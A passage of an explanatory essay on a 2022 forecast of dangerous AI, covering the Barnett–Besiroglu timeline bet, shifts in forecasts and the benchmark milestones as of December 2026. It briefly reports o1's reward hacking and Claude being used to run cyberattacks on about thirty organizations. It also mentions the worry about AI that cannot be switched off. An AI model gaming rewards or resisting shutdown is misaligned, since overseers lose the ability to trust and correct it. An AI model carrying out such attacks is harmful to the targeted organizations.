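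A commenter who had bet against Barnett thought he should have shifted his timelines further. The commenter argued that if existing models could already do much of this and nobody had noticed, they were more capable than people had assumed in April. The commenter offered a second bet with a harder test in place of MATH, but Barnett said he knew of no good substitute and declined.

In a later retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones one by one and was "quite shocked" by his own reasoning.

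- **MMLU:** scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years. Guessing gets 25%, so he no longer thought 80% showed much competence. A reader disagreed, noting that ordinary people average about 35% and experts about 90%.
- **Training run:** the computing power in the largest runs had been doubling every six months. If that continued for another three and a half years, he would easily lose.
- **MATH:** he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight.
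- **APPS:** DeepMind's work on AlphaCode, a program that writes code, had shown that incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's tests.
- **Olympiad gold:** he had relied on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who may have exaggerated the difficulty.
- **Tesla:** most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the bar was lower than he had imagined.
- **Dishes:** he still thought he had been right.

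Barnett gave a blunter summary on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He said that his timelines had been too long, and that he had not seen that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed down a lot. The second admission matters more for judging the April dispute, because anyone who extended the existing trends could have predicted the result without believing that the week's papers were special.

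Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, although he had not strictly lost yet. OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted GPT-4 had met that condition. He thought any victory would now be a technicality, and he did not look forward to people declaring for years that he had lost. He did not ask Besiroglu to concede with him, and Besiroglu did so separately on 23 December 2023. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

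### Why Barnett still said 2047

After the first concession, a reader argued that Barnett should adopt Not Relevant's window of 2025 to 2029, since the bet had been meant to test it. Barnett, whose median was then 2047, replied that people used "AGI" for very different things. Over two years, he said, his median had fallen from about 2030 to 2025 for a system that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for one that radically transforms human life.

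Barnett (2022) had already explained the second figure in *Updating my AI timelines* on 5 December 2022. It was his median for transformative AI, which he defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something comparably important. ChatGPT had helped persuade him that long chains of reasoning were not a serious barrier for language models, mostly by showing him capabilities he had failed to get out of GPT-3. His own forecasting model had produced a median of 2037. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, possibly to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

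His most likely single date was around 2035, twelve years before his median. The median was later because he allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole way of thinking was wrong. Without these, he leaned towards a date before 2039.

So Barnett could concede the bet and keep his 2047 forecast without contradicting himself. He wrote that AI could probably be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it made the economy grow that fast. Not Relevant's forecast was about dangerous capability, so Barnett's was not a reply to it, and by the end of 2022 the two were much closer than their dates suggest.

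### How far other forecasters moved

Barnett's other stated reason for changing his mind was that almost everyone else was changing theirs. He tried to allow for a bandwagon effect and still thought the shift was meaningful. It was most visible on Metaculus, where three questions are easy to confuse. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, asked people on the EA Forum for figures, and a reply on 20 April gave the Metaculus medians as 2032 for "weakly general AI", 2045 for "general AI" and 2032 for AI able to develop AI software. The large drop that month was in the median for "weakly general AI", defined as one system that can pass a kind of Turing test, do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and play a video game, among other things.

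Leong (2022) reported the drop on the EA Forum on 12 April, in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. *Mantic Monday* also recorded it six days later. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a blog post by an amused outsider, kept a log for the rest of the year.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Before the April drop | about 2042 |
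| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The April drop was the sharpest in the question's history, but it only brought the forecast back to where it had been in 2020. Between April and June, the median moved another three years earlier, to its earliest date yet.

Part of the April movement may have come from a change in who was forecasting. Commenters under Leong's post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, with about 60 arriving in the last few days. If the existing forecasters had all kept their predictions and all 70 newcomers had given early dates, the new median would have been at the old group's 38th percentile. Metaculus also gives recent predictions more weight, so the newcomers could have moved the headline figure further. Nobody in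 the thread could tell how much of the movement came from newcomers and how much from existing forecasters changing their minds, and one commenter admitted they did not know whether the newcomers had thought carefully or panicked.

Scott Alexander's worry about an information cascade fits these numbers. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* also gave a precedent, an earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano that had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. But a cascade among anxious readers in April does not easily explain why the forecast kept falling through the year. The forecast for the stricter "general AI" question fell too. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that by 24 March 2023 it was about ten years away, roughly 2033, after standing at 2045 eleven months earlier. Leong wondered whether this might be the fire alarm.

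Ajeya Cotra's revision probably mattered more to the people Not Relevant wanted to reach, since Karnofsky's estimates had drawn on Cotra's report. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the revision on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra now gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The most important change was to the system Cotra was forecasting. Cotra had previously imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon deliver the rest. Cotra had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

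Cotra said these changes were gradual, over two years, and that no especially sharp change had prompted the update. She also acknowledged some social pressure. Most of her friends already had a gut feeling that timelines were short, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early.

Forecasts from researchers outside this circle hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected answers between 12 June and 3 August from 738 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. It repeated the 2016 question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date moved from 2061 to 2059, the small shift that O'Gara had reported. AI Impacts pointed out that the expected wait had shortened by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six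 of those years had passed between the surveys. The figure also excludes answers to a similar question about automating all jobs, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

These researchers answered after PaLM and DALL-E 2 had appeared, so most of them evidently did not see the spring's results as a turning point. When the survey was repeated in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the estimate was 13 years earlier. Researchers' views on safety had already changed by 2022, when 69% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

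Very little of this can be credited to Not Relevant's post. Cotra's changes had been building for two years, the Metaculus forecast fell furthest below its old range after attention to the post had faded, and Barnett's list of reasons for updating does not mention the post. Leong's April report used it only as a convenient list of papers. Leong guessed that four of those papers had caused the drop, and attributed the links in a footnote to "a recent Less Wrong post by someone anonymous". The bet, however, was a direct answer to the post. Barnett and Besiroglu quoted the post's forecast at the top of their offer, and the bet led Barnett to download the MATH problems and look at them.

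## How the forecast and the call to act had fared by December 2026

Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the bet even if they had waited until the first deadline to concede. They would lose if AI reached two of their seven milestones, and it had reached both of the mathematical ones by the end of 2025. The status of the other five is less clear than the early concessions suggest.

| Milestone | Literal terms met by 1 January 2026? | Met by December 2026? |
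|---|---|---|
| MMLU, over 80% in every subject | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| $1 billion or $10^{30}$-operation training run | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| MATH, over 90% | Yes, judging by a 500-problem subset | Yes |
| APPS, over 80% of competition problems | Not shown | Not shown, but current models could probably do it |
| Olympiad gold | Yes | Yes |
| Dish-handling robot | Unresolved | Unresolved |
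| Tesla's self-driving software | Unresolved | Unresolved |

### Two clear wins and two broken yardsticks

MATH was the first of the bet's benchmarks to be beaten. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 94.8%. *HARP* (2024), a paper on a harder mathematics benchmark, points out that this score came from MATH-500, a subset of the full test. Luck could move a score on 500 problems by about two points either way, so o1 would very probably have passed 90% on the whole set. Leaked test problems are a more serious worry. The bet excluded models that had seen test problems during training, and one reader of the offer linked to evidence that MATH problems had leaked into training data. But leaks are unlikely to explain most of the result, because o1 also averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME,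 a harder and newer exam on which OpenAI's previous model averaged 12%.

The Olympiad gold came in 2025. AI models solved every problem except the sixth, according to the forum post *Hurtling through 2026*. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, so five perfect solutions earn 35 out of 42, which was that year's cutoff for gold according to *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*. The problems were new, so they met the bet's condition that they must not have been in the training data.

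GPT-4's high average on MMLU had prompted Barnett to concede, but the bet applied its threshold to every subject separately, and the virology answer key is badly faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 had some kind of error, and the official answer was wrong for about 30. A test taker who knew everything would therefore score about 70%.

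The models' results fit this explanation. Gema and colleagues took their starting scores from a leaderboard that Mai and Liang set up in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) to test every model with standard prompts. The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on all the virology questions and about 90% on those without errors. A model could pass 80% on the original questions by memorizing the wrong answers, but the bet's rule against cheating excluded that. So the milestone may be impossible to reach without cheating, though Barnett came to regard it as too easy.

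For APPS, the bet required a published result, and published scores remain far below the threshold. *SEMAG* (2026), a paper on having several AI agents write code together, reports 34.8% for the best method it tested. But all its APPS results used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which solved 13% without help. Current models do much better on similar problems. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a 99% success rate on 33 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, across seven programming languages. LeetCode's problems differ from those in APPS, so this isn't proof, but a current model would probably pass if someone ran the test.

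The other three milestones do not affect who won, but Barnett and Besiroglu defined them to require specific evidence. A demonstration video of the robot counts only if it comes with a failure rate and enough detail to work out how long ten dishes take. Tesla itself has to publish an error rate for its cars that includes the mistakes human drivers stepped in to prevent, so crash statistics are not enough. The cost of the training run has to be for a single model. Barnett told one reader that a $2 billion supercomputer used to train ten models would not necessarily qualify.

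In 2025 a LessWrong commenter found it interesting that the bet's benchmark and maths items had all been met while the two "real world" items had not. This is a fair summary of what AI could do, but under the terms of the bet the MMLU and APPS thresholds had not strictly been met. The comment also leaves out the training run. Not Relevant had thought the MMLU and APPS thresholds were the most likely to be met, but the two maths tests settled the bet.

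### How dangerous is "extremely dangerous"?

The bet was only a stand-in for the forecast of "extremely dangerous levels of capability". By December 2026, 20 months of the forecast's 48-month window had passed. Whether the forecast has come true so far depends on how one reads that undefined phrase.

It could mean that AI gives people who want to do harm a powerful new tool. By that standard, the forecast has arguably come true already. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up login details that did not work. Even so, the model did work that would once have taken a team of experienced hackers.

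The evidence from biology is older and less direct. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers models released up to April 2025, the month the window opened. The best score on the text-only part of a difficult virology test had more than quadrupled since late 2022, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. The test measures only how well models answer questions about laboratory work, and someone who wanted to make a pathogen would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

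Another possible meaning is that AI can do long, complicated work alone, including improving AI. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures this by the "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months for six years. At that pace it more than triples each year, so a model limited to short tasks would soon have much more capable successors.

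Extending a trend can go wrong even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software. The best score had already reached 72%, and scores usually approach the maximum quickly from that level, so some forecasters expected about 90% by the end of the year. The result was closer to 80%. The page's author thought the forecasters' arguments were broadly right and was puzzled by the shortfall, which flawed questions did not seem to explain. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out much of what a research job involves.

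The forecast had not yet come true by December 2026 under its most demanding reading, which is also the closest to the post's argument. Not Relevant was worried about a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off, and nobody had reported such a system.

### The predicted route

Not Relevant had also hinted that someone might build a dangerous system by taking a program that learns to plan and having it plan in language. OpenAI's o1 resembles this in one important way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through problems in written steps, notice its mistakes and try another approach when one fails. Its scores rose smoothly both with more training and with more time to think. The resemblance is loose, because the system Not Relevant had in mind would predict the result of each action with a separate model of the world, which o1 lacks. The commenter who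 called the claim about planning agents "pretty strong" had reason to want more support for it, but by 2024 some existed.

The announcement also bears on the argument about control. Wei Dai had hoped to teach language models how to behave by telling them in words, and Not Relevant had doubted that this teaching would survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried something like Dai's approach by teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. An early version, o1-preview, responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. That is encouraging, though refusing a harmful request is much easier than accepting a shutdown. OpenAI also observed some reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its trainers wanted, and said that reading a model's reasoning is useful only if it is "faithful and legible". Dai's hope and Not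 Relevant's worry were both reasonable, and neither has been shown to be wrong.

### Researchers who expected a long wait

AI researchers were still giving distant dates well after ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 on when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. For a similar question about automating every job, the date was 2116. These dates are hard to compare with Not Relevant's because the milestones cover every task or every job. A single profession that is hard to automate could delay them by years, and an AI might be able to break into most companies' networks without meeting either milestone.

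Such surveys also seem to tend toward dates that are too late. In 2022 the first question had produced a date of about 2060. A revision that large in little more than a year suggests that the researchers had expected too little progress.

The long timelines that EA relied on in 2022 had a similar fault. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis by a critic named Crox, who compared Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently developers use it. Faster growth than she assumed should move her model's dates earlier.

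This evidence does not make the 2047 forecast wrong, because people can underestimate the next few years of progress and still be right that the last few professions will take decades. But it weakens the case that O'Gara and others made in 2022, which relied heavily on what most experts expected.

### Why no outcome can confirm 30%

If AI that everyone agrees is extremely dangerous appears in 2028, Not Relevant's forecast of about 30% will have done better than the commenter's forecast of about 10%, because it gave the event three times the probability. A forecast of 90% would have done better still, by another factor of three. If no such AI appears by April 2029, the 10% forecast will have done slightly better, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance and Not Relevant's gave it about 70%. Neither result would be surprising for a forecast of 30%. Testing whether someone's 30% forecasts are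 well calibrated would take many such forecasts from the same person, to see whether about three in ten came true.

The passing of time is a little informative as well. Take the most demanding reading, on which nothing has happened yet, and assume that the original 30% was spread evenly over the window. With 28 of the 48 months left, the chance for the remainder should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times \frac{28}{48}}{0.7 + 0.3 \times \frac{28}{48}} = 0.20$$

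The 20% figure seems too low. It would be right for someone who had seen no news in the 20 months since April 2025, but most of the news in that time has supported a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, has more recently put a 28% chance on transformative AI arriving before the US presidential term ends in January 2029. That is close to Not Relevant's figure, even though transformative AI is probably harder to reach than the event Not Relevant forecast.

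The critic who complained in 2022 about "baseball fields worth of wiggle room" was therefore right about the wording. Supporters can cite the attacks that Claude carried out and say the forecast came true, while opponents can point out that people can still turn the machines off. Even so, the forecast has held up better than most of the objections to it, and those who thought it absurdly high would now have trouble explaining why.

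### Was the pushback wrong?

In 2025 another LessWrong commenter wrote that the post had been right and "the pushback was wrong". The commenter said that people who disagreed with the post had lost their bets, and that the EA community would plausibly have been better off spending its influence on advocacy and talking openly about short timelines. A reply agreed that the change in timelines had been correct but objected that there was still no concrete proposal for action.

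Much of the pushback in 2022 was about the plan, and no AI result since then could show that the plan would have worked. Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet, but few of the other critics had bet anything, and several of them had shared Not Relevant's alarm at that week's papers.

The commenter also got some of the history wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than seven months after the retraction, not one month after it. The commenter also believed that Anthropic already had the first version of Claude when the post appeared, so that "the knowledge was available to the community". By the usual account, Anthropic finished training that version in the summer of 2022, although it was already working on conversational assistants in April. In any case, a model that only a company's staff can use is poor evidence for a public alarm, because the staff might be more convinced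 but could not show anyone else why.

### The alarms that did sound

Large public warnings began the following spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and some of the field's most respected scientists signed it.

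Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also changed course. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had told readers to expect failure and aim for dignity. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on communicating the danger, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience.

These efforts made the danger a respectable subject, but they did not produce the limits that Not Relevant wanted. The six-month pause never happened, and companies went on to train much stronger models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations generally take on extra duties, such as testing it for serious risks, but the Act does not cap the computing power they may use. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which shows that governments can control the supply of chips.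 But the US did so to stay ahead of China, whereas Not Relevant had hoped that the two countries would hold back together.

An alarm in April 2022 would probably not have done better. It would have come less than a year before the pause letter, with far less famous backers and with four research papers as evidence instead of a chatbot that anyone could try. An early start might have helped in other ways, for example by giving sympathetic researchers time to work out proposals that governments could adopt once the public was paying attention. The extinction statement also counts against the fear in 2022 that speaking up would lose EA its credibility with AI experts, since many leading experts signed it. But under Not Relevant's plan, limits were supposed to follow once the experts were persuaded. Many had been persuaded by the middle of 2023, and the companies they worked for were still racing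 more than three years later.
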